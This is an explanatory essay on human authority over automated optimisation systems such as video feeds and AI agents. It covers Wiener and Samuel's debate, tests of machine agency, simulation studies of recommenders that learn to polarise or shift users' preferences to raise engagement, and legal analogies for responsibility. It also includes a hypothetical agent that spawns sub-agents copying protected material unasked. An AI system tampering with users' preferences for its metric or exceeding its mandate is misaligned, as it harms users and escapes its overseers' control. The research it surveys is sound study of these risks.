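# Human authority over automated optimisation systems that act on their own

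## What are automated optimisation systems, and what is authority over them?

An optimisation system is software that chooses actions by predicting how much each one would raise a measured quantity, called its objective. The video feed on a phone, the software that reprices hotel rooms and the filter that sorts job applications can all be optimisation systems. So can an AI agent, which is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal using software, accounts or other systems. These systems act without a person deciding each step, which raises two questions. Can the institutions that rely on them keep the power to decide? And can the developers who build them, or the deployers who put them to use, disclaim responsibility for the results by calling the system a passive tool or by saying that it acted on its own?

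### The parts of an optimisation system

A feed of short videos is a common example. When a user swipes past a clip, a recommender system, which is an optimisation system that chooses and orders what a user sees, picks the next one. The available actions are the clips it could play. The objective is some mix of behaviours that the platform's owner wants more of, such as minutes watched, likes and shares. For each clip, the system predicts how likely the user is to behave in those ways and uses a formula to combine the predictions into one score. It plays the clip with the highest score, then records what the user does. This feedback helps train the system to make later predictions.

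Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes such a loop on Facebook Reels. Meta's ranking formula already included several goals, and engineers added a term for the probability that a user engages with a video after seeing that a friend has interacted with it. Meta feeds data on how users respond back into training.

Twitter published the weights in its own formula in 2023, and they make the arithmetic concrete. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* quotes one analyst's reading of them: a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. The score was roughly the predicted probability of each action, multiplied by its weight and added up:

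score = (weight of like × probability of like) + (weight of reply × probability of reply) + …

With a weight of 0.5 for likes and 27 for replies, an invented post A with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.027, or about 0.18. Post B, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.27, or 0.32. B goes to the top, although the reader is three times as likely to like A. Employees chose the weight of 27 that put B first, though none of them would have chosen B for that reader.

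Later designs rely less on hand-written rules. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts to raise likes and reduce blocks, using an AI model that learns from each user's past interactions. People still had to decide that likes should count in a post's favour and blocks against it.

### Why the objective is a stand-in

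Software can only raise a quantity that it can measure, and what people want from a feed is hard to measure. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work on ranking at Google, describes this difficulty for YouTube Shorts. A user may watch a clip to the end out of enjoyment or inertia. She may leave early because she disliked it, because it satisfied her quickly, or because she was looking for something else. Clip length also distorts the measurements, since raw watch time depends heavily on it and the share of the clip watched favours short clips. The paper proposes a model that predicts how much of the behaviour the clip's length, the session and the user's habits would explain, and treats mainly the remainder as evidence of preference. In live tests the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, though that measure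 is also a proxy.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows how wide the gap can be. Meta asked users, in the middle of their feed, how well a video matched their interests. Its earlier rules for guessing those interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several other studies in which questionnaires tracked preferences better than behaviour did. But few users answer surveys, so the system has to predict everyone else's answers and use those predictions to rank videos.

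Users and owners also want different things. An owner usually cares about views because they bring in money. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), a field experiment with 516,201 users of a large video platform, puts revenue at 1.6 to 1.7 US cents per view and estimates that a better recommender would add 6.2 billion completed views a year, worth $101–108 million. The estimate assumes that revenue rises in step with views and that all 500 million monthly users would respond as those in the experiment did. Owners also want people to come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta object to clicks and likes because they do not capture whether a recommendation helps bring users back to the platform. Meta counted even the deployment of the survey of users' interests a success partly because retention and engagement rose. A system can therefore do very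 well on its objective while its users, its owner, or both get something they did not want.

### Operational agency, authority and answerability

The feed can choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one, a capacity that can be called operational agency. The term does not imply that the feed is conscious or morally responsible, and theories of agency differ on whether a recommender is an agent in any fuller sense.

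The similarly named *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is a separate legal proposal. It starts from the observation that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) deals with either a tool under someone's control or a person who can be sued, and that modern AI systems fit neither description. In its example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. None of the software can be a defendant, and the user never asked for any copying. Under the proposed framework, courts would examine the system's observable behaviour, including its goal-directedness and safeguards, as evidence of fault among the people behind it, without making the system a legal person.

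People arguing about such cases often confuse four relations that a person or firm can have to an outcome. Suppose the feed shows a long series of extreme-dieting clips to a fourteen-year-old, who falls ill.

Decision authority is the recognised right and practical power to set a system's goal, overrule its actions and stop it. A founder with a controlling stake might have only this authority. He can change the formula, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm, no regulator or board can question him, and no statute covers the case. Responsibility means deserving blame or praise. An engineer who noticed the pattern in test data, kept quiet and then left the company may well deserve blame, although she never had a say over the formula, nobody can now make her explain and no law makes her pay.

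Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. It can fall on a compliance officer who joined after the child fell ill. She must answer the regulator's questions even though she did nothing wrong, has no power over the ranking and owes the family no money. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it. The platform's insurer may have this duty and pay the family, though it does not run the feed, is not to blame for the harm and need not explain it to anyone.

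In a shop with one owner, all four usually fall to the same person. A large platform spreads them across departments and outside firms. With automation, there may also be no one who meets the conditions for responsibility, even though someone should. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Decision authority itself can also be split, because it combines a right with a power. A technician can have the password to stop a feed without being authorised to stop it. A committee can also be entitled to review a system but have no means of changing it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Around 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but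 the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

### Three positions for a person

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. They differ mainly in where they place the person.

A person may approve each action before it takes effect. This is workable for a loan or a job offer, but not for a feed. Users in the field experiment received 52 recommendations a month on average. If all 500 million monthly users received as many, the total would be 26 billion a month, or about 10,000 every second. If reviewers spent five seconds on each clip, the platform would need 50,000 of them working at all times. Where approval is feasible, it can still be a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

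Alternatively, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The EDPS defines human oversight in roughly this way, with at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in if necessary. It gives most weight to real-time supervision, in which an operator can still act before an output takes effect. On a video platform, for example, staff might watch for a surge in harmful clips and be able to remove them.

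People can also set only the goals and the limits. They choose the weights, exclude certain material, and leave every individual choice to the software. Feeds usually work this way, and the option is increasingly available for AI agents. Mukherjee and Chang cite OpenAI developer documentation describing a setting for when an agent must ask for approval. One option is fully autonomous execution, so a user can go from approving every step to approving none by changing that setting.

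One organisation may use all three positions at once, approving account bans one by one, monitoring for surges and setting weights for the rest. The positions differ in what a person decides. An engineer who sets a weight decides on a policy and may never learn how it affected a particular viewer. Her authority over the results then depends on whether the objective expresses what she wants and whether she learns of a failure in time to act on it, conditions that people disputed long before feeds existed.

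### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He also rejected the inference people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

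Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple version gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning version also reviews past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, he reported, such programs could beat their programmers, and so they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The feed has recognisably the same design, with a weighted score that is improved by feedback.

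Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and criticism is useless by then. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator may be able to stop the machine but not know that he should. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really hold and not "merely a colorful imitation of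 it".

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in September. He had particular standing because he had written a celebrated checkers program himself (University of Alberta, *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*). He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the aside "Wiener to the contrary" in that sentence. In Samuel's view, any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. He held this view for the rest of his career. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), commenting on Wiener's work, complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying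 the computer for man's failings".

The two men were largely answering different questions. Wiener asked whether people can keep control of a machine that works faster than they can follow. Samuel argued that the machine is an instrument because its purposes come from people. Both can be right, since a checkers program may have no aim except the one its author gave it and still make moves that he could neither predict nor match. Samuel's reply therefore does little to answer the bottle factory example, where the machine carries out the owner's instruction exactly and the instruction itself is the problem. His reply does count against blaming the machine, and Wiener did not dispute this. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener suggested that one motive for automating a decision is the wish to shift responsibility for it onto a device that nobody fully understands and that has "a presumed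 objectivity". He compared this to issuing blank cartridges to a firing squad, which lets each man think that he may not have fired a fatal shot.

The same book adds that to keep control, people must be able to check intermediate results and turn back when these look wrong. People usually reach their goals this way, so that, in Wiener's phrase, "the feedback goes through us". A machine that handles the feedback itself, and that nobody can inspect until the end, takes away the chance to turn back. Wiener would not have wanted to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over.

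Samuel wrote his program and gave it its goal, so "the intentions of the human programmer" were clearly his own. His position is harder to apply to a modern feed, where engineers write the model, managers choose the weights, the owner wants revenue, and the recorded behaviour of millions of users shapes the predictions. Even if every purpose in the system came from people, we would still have to decide which of them is responsible for the next clip it shows.

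## In what sense does a recommender system act?

A feed has operational agency because it picks and plays clips without a person deciding on each one. A thermostat arguably has this too, though few people would call a thermostat an agent. Whether a feed acts in some fuller sense is partly a factual question, which depends on what the system responds to and whether it can do better at its objective by changing the person who uses it.

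### Crook's eight dimensions

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook scores systems on eight properties instead of sorting them into tools and agents. He chose the eight by collecting the properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers associate with agency, then merging those that overlapped. A system's eight scores make up its agential profile. His main example is a neural network that recommends videos on a platform like YouTube. Engineers train it to maximise watch time using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward.

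| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's score for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular outcomes in varied conditions | High |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Fitting behaviour to the context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate |
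| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low |

The two highest scores result from how the system is trained. Engineers adjust the whole network at once to raise a single number, so its parts work closely together and everything it does is aimed at raising that number. The system learns well enough to suggest suitable videos even though most users never come across most videos, but it needs more data than an animal would and cannot apply what it has learned to a different task. It cannot come up with a new kind of action, although it can choose from a huge and changing catalogue.

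The low scores also have concrete reasons. The recommender does nothing until a user prompts it. It can plan a sequence of recommendations but has no lasting memory to make it the same individual from one week to the next. It cannot consider whether watch time is worth pursuing. It runs on physical machines but has no body to move or keep alive.

These are rough judgements. Crook also compares the recommender with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot in a chart, but he estimated the values and calls the chart purely illustrative. He accepts that others might choose different dimensions. Even so, the profile helps to explain why people misunderstand each other when they discuss feeds. Someone who thinks of an agent as a creature that has a body and acts for reasons will notice the bottom of the table, while someone who thinks of it as anything that pursues a goal effectively will notice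 the top.

### Why users may miss it

Crook mainly argues that this combination of scores is itself a risk. Psychologists have found that people recognise agents quickly and without deliberate thought, using cues such as a body, movement that starts from within, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. But some traits that make an agent hard to deal with are not visible. For example, a person may be difficult to bargain with because she learns quickly and adapts.

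He gives the example of a runner who meets a stray dog. If the dog growls, the runner slows down or changes her route, because she recognises that the dog has aims of its own and starts to protect hers. A video feed gives no such warning. The user sees a list of clips, takes no precautions, and may form habits that she would have resisted if she had noticed that something was adapting to her.

People recognise agents partly by their goal-directedness, and the recommender scores high on it. Crook's argument therefore holds only if the recommender's goal is hard for users to see. That is plausible, since a user sees only her own screen and never the objective, but the scores alone do not establish it.

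The risk arises when the system is also adversarial, which Crook defines by behaviour. System A is adversarial to system B if A behaves as if it were maximising some measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are those a person chooses on reflection and revisits from time to time, such as staying healthy or doing well at work. An action goes against such a goal if a reasonable alternative would have made the goal more likely to be achieved. A student who wants to pass an exam but watches clips until two in the morning acts against her goal, because sleeping would have improved her chances. System A does not need to represent B's goals or intend harm.

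A watch-time objective fits the definition only in part. An hour of videos that teaches someone to cook adds as much watch time as an hour they regret. Crook answers that platforms profit from excessive use in particular, and that excessive use goes against users' goals. On that reading, a feed is adversarial towards some users some of the time, and can be harmless or helpful to others.

Crook then sets four conditions for a system's agential profile to help explain a harm. The user must be harmed by acting against her higher-order goals while using the system. The system must be adversarial towards her. The harm must depend on the system's agential abilities, so that a cruder system would have done less damage. It must also depend on her failure to recognise the system as an agent, so that recognising it would have reduced the harm.

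Crook applies these conditions to compulsive use of digital platforms and concedes that the fourth is the most contentious. His evidence for it, which he calls merely suggestive, is that people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it differently. This condition matters because he proposes that, if further studies support him, the law could require platforms to tell users that they are dealing with a partly agential system. Such a notice would not protect anyone if recognition makes no difference to how people behave.

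### Other tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires less of a system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that an agent is something whose behaviour we can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. A feed easily meets this definition, because anyone who knew that Twitter's formula gave heavy weight to replies could predict that posts likely to draw replies would rank higher, without knowing anything else about the software.

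But a thing can serve an objective by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They point out that a formal version of the stance that considers only what a system actually does could wrongly count the rock as an agent, because it is perfect for reducing the flow of water.

Under their own test, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

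The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, it had been going right because of the cheese. If it keeps going right, it was only something that moves to the right.

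Further interventions can distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its design process. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process passes the test, but the policy is frozen once training ends and generally fails.

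By this test, the model that picks clips for a feed between updates is not an agent, however skilfully it picks. The larger system that includes the company's retraining does qualify, because it records how users respond and updates the model on the results. If clips of a certain kind stopped holding people's attention, the next version would show fewer of them, even if no employee noticed the change.

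Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four marks that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if built or trained to achieve a measurable objective.
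- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of writing a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and compiles the notes. A more agentic system does all of this given only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without calling them agents.

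A feed shows the first three marks strongly. Its engineers specify a score but not which clip should achieve it, nobody reviews the choice before the clip appears, and the score is a number. The fourth mark, planning, varies with the design. A recommender that predicts only the response to the next clip plans little, but one trained on the total from a long series of clips may plan a lot.

Taken together, these accounts imply that a regularly retrained feed acts in the sense that what it plays depends on how playing it affects people. Neither a hammer nor a printed television schedule has this property. The property does not require an inner life, and Chan and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not about consciousness or moral agency.

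### Are the designers still in control?

Chan and colleagues report that Johnson and Verdicchio took the opposite view in 2017, holding that the people who design computational artefacts control how these behave. Johnson and Verdicchio also warned of "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems became what they are without human intervention. Other critics go further and call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the technology, including the badly paid workers it depends on.

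Chan and colleagues also worry about hiding the people behind a system, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that designers do not fully control a system that learns from its surroundings and responds to them, because it can produce outcomes that nobody foresaw. These outcomes need not be bugs, since an agentic system can surprise its designers while working exactly as they built it. Chan and colleagues also argue that calling a system an agent does not lessen human responsibility, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. If people rule out machine agency from the start, they will find it hard to notice when they are handing decisions over to machines.

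The dispute resembles the one between Wiener and Samuel. The designers of a feed can change its objective, retrain it or switch it off, and Chan and colleagues do not deny this in their paper. But the designers often cannot predict how the system will raise its score. Wiener would have counted their power to change it as control only if they found out in time what it was doing. It is easy to construct a case in which designers choose every part of a system without choosing the result.

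### Two clips

Suppose, using invented figures, that a recommender can show a user either of two clips. If it shows clip X, she watches for 5 minutes and her tastes stay the same, so she watches the next clip for 5 minutes as well. If it shows clip Y, she watches for only 4 minutes, but the clip changes her tastes so that she watches the next one for 8.

A system that maximises the next step compares 5 minutes with 4 and plays X. A system that maximises the total compares 5 + 5 = 10 with 4 + 8 = 12 and plays Y. Its engineers asked only for more viewing time, and it got more by changing the user. It can do this without a concept of taste, as long as people in its training data who saw Y went on to watch for longer.

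Engineers often choose something in between and multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. X is then worth 5 + 5γ and Y is worth 4 + 8γ, so Y is worth more whenever γ is greater than one third. With γ at 0.2 the user keeps her tastes and with γ at 0.9 she does not, though the engineer who picks the value may well think of it as a technical setting.

The two systems differ under the causal test. Suppose Y had no effect on the user's tastes, so that the following clip earned 5 minutes either way. Y's total would fall to 9 and the second system would play X, so it plays Y only because Y changes her tastes. The next-step system plays X in both cases. It can still change people's tastes by accident. If Y earned 6 minutes now, it would play Y and her tastes would shift just the same, but the shift would have no part in the choice.

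The totals would be the same whether video Y got her interested in astronomy or introduced her to a conspiracy theory, so they don't show whether the change is bad.

### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would find a strategy like playing Y. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise her long-term engagement. Their formal criterion is the comparison in the two-clip example. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

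Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents each user as three probabilities of clicking, one for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. When the recommender shows a partisan user an article from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, though they stress that the rule is greatly simplified.

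The recommender is given the number of articles it has recommended from each source and the number of those the user clicked, but not the probabilities. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward to expect from each possible action in each situation. Large platforms would use a version built on neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might have learned a harmless policy by chance.

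After training on five users with different political leanings, the recommender followed a three-phase plan. With a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed her leaning. In the second quarter it showed her mainly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed her mainly left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise under the model. It followed the same phases with users it had not been trained on.

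A rough calculation shows why the middle phase can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3. If 15 left-wing articles are still to come, the recommender recovers this loss once her chance of clicking each one has risen by 0.02.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It achieved a similar total, which suggests that a platform could give up tampering and lose little. But the result also suggests that training can lead to tampering even where there is little to gain, since the original recommender arrived at much the same policy each time they retrained it.

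Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users and chose a learner that was bound to find the best policy. Their simulation is therefore good evidence that maximising total clicks rewards tampering wherever such an effect exists. It is weak evidence about whether a commercial system, with millions of items and noisy data, would find that strategy, and they say that their work contributes less to answering this question.

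In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a platform could predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid those shifts. They simulated users, representing each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and starting everyone near 130 degrees. They used a model from economics in which users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. They also made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near either of two points on the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there.

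In a comparison of two recommenders, the one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pulled users strongly away from where they had started and gathered them in one region. The other, a next-step recommender, did the same to a lesser degree.

To measure the damage, Carroll and colleagues valued the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers called "natural" shifts. They also trained versions of both recommenders whose objective weighted all three values equally and so penalised moving users away from their initial or natural preferences.

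| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the next-step one, but its users' eventual choices had roughly no value by the standards they had started with. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising might not consider slight.

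A real platform cannot directly observe its users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with a model of users trained only on recorded recommendations and choices. The model's estimates were sometimes far off, but it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, and training against it still produced a recommender that stayed much closer to users' initial and natural preferences. These results are encouraging for testing feeds before release, but they have limits. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which will not be true of all real settings. Random recommendations also only crudely approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender, and the penalty can discourage changes that a user would welcome.

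A different remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks she makes, so that it gains nothing by changing her. Kenton and colleagues used their causal test to show that this can fail. If the platform built the model from past clicks, the data already reflect how people change in response to recommendations, and the recommender can still adapt to those changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a more everyday problem. A user may become interested in politics of her own accord, and a system that relies on an old model of her would keep showing her very little political content.

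### What is known about deployed systems

It is well established that the content people see can influence them. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simple changes to what a service displayed affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. It is much harder to show that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users because doing so improves the metric it optimises.

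Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. Platforms also value return visits, and a system trained to increase them is rewarded for what users do later. However, Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems able to make open-ended decisions over long periods without human intervention had not yet reached widespread public deployment. Both accounts can be true if platforms were using reinforcement learning over fairly short time horizons.

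Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders exert undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences in practice. One obstacle is that platforms observe behaviour and must guess the preferences behind it. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so if Alice later reads a lot about elections, we cannot tell from her clicks alone whether the feed created that interest or responded to one she already had.

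Crook draws on studies of heavy use. Hasan, Jha and Liu reported in 2018 that using recommender systems significantly increased excessive use of video websites, and Cao and colleagues reported in 2020 that personalisation increased people's attachment to social media, which led to addictive behaviour. These findings support the claim that recommenders can keep people online for longer than is good for them. They are not evidence of tampering, because a recommender that optimises only its choice of the next clip could have the same effect just by choosing well.

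A more direct test would randomly assign users to a next-step or a long-term version of the same feed, and use questionnaires to track their interests and opinions outside it. A difference between the groups would show that planning ahead changes people in ways that next-step ranking does not. Platforms are in the best position to run this experiment, since they control the ranking and some already survey their users. Outsiders are in a much worse position because, as Crook notes, companies often keep the performance measures they train on secret. A user therefore generally cannot find out whether her feed is optimised for the next five minutes or the next five months.

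## How far do comparisons with tools, employees and companies hold?

The law already has rules about who is responsible when a tool breaks, an employee makes a mistake or a dog bites someone. Courts and lawmakers tend to borrow one of these rules when they face a new technology, so who is held responsible depends largely on what they think the technology resembles.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how such comparisons influence policy. He argues that they affect what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems lawmakers take up and how judges rule. In a 2011 study he cites, people who read about crime described as a "beast" leaned towards tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies like those used in public health. Law and order was still the more popular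 response in the second group.

The choice of comparison can matter more in court. Plaintiffs suing the companies behind AI image generators described the software as a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Critics replied that it stores no such copies and is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The first description implies copying, and the second implies that training may be lawful. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

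Maas thinks a comparison can be more or less suitable for a purpose but cannot be wrong, and he does not say which is best. The purpose here is to find out who is responsible when an optimisation system causes harm, and each of six comparisons already implies an answer.

### A tool

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should treat machines as tools. She used "slaves" to mean owned servants, not owned people. Her definition of "robot" covers anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, including software assistants.

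Her argument begins with the fact that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots. People also determine robots' goals, if only indirectly, by deciding how a robot will learn. She concludes that the ordinary rule for tools should apply. Under that rule, the operator takes the blame for damage and the credit for benefits, and can sue the manufacturer if the tool was badly made.

Bryson worried that people would use talk of machines making decisions to excuse organisations. She compared this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when their commanders had created the environment they worked in. She also gave the example of an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport when a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning. By saving on staff, the railway has also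 reduced its responsibility to passengers from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do.

Bryson (2015) argued in *Clones should not be slaves* that people will own whatever they manufacture and should not own beings with moral claims, so they should not manufacture machines that have such claims.

Bryson accepts that machines act. She calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor", and her claim is only about who is responsible for it. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, goes further and disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that agents act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves, and that machines currently cannot do these things. She also writes that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. Owners have to achieve that control, and calling the system a tool does not give it to them.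 A platform owns its feed as completely as a carpenter owns a hammer, but it cannot predict what the feed will do as reliably as the carpenter can predict where the hammer will land.

It is also unclear who the operator is. The viewer holds the phone, the platform sets the objective, and the software picks the clip. With AI agents, this uncertainty gives both the user and the developer an excuse, because each can describe the agent as the other's tool. In the market-report example, the user can blame the developer for the copying. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the developer may invoke the principle, from a 1984 case about Sony's video recorders, that protects makers of general-purpose tools with substantial lawful uses.

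### An employee or legal agent

Employers give employees general tasks and leave the details to them, much as people do with AI agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks software to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora with some beach time and "cool experiences". The software has to choose the flights, hotel and excursions, as a human assistant would.

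Applying the legal rule for employees to automated systems would help victims. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that such rules are meant to let people act through others without escaping the consequences of their choices.

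However, legal agency requires consent on both sides. The principal must show that she agrees to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must agree to do so. Unlike a travel agent, booking software cannot accept or refuse a job. According to Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law, an organisation can therefore be an agent, but a machine or computer program cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, the alleged agent is the company that sells the software.

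Some parts of agency law would still work for software, because they depend on what other people believe. An agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website to quote prices, customers may reasonably believe that the shop will honour them. Similarly, the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which TinyFish quotes, does not let anyone reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that other law attributes the software's action to the person bound by the contract.

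Rules that depend on the agent's state of mind are harder to apply to software. An employee's act falls outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, as when a delivery driver crashes on a private errand. Software has no private purposes, so this exception would either never apply or need a new test. For example, a feed that promotes harmful clips because they raise watch time is serving the purpose its owner gave it. The rule also depends on the employer's right to control how the employee works, and a shop that rents a model from a developer may have little control over how the model reaches its answers.

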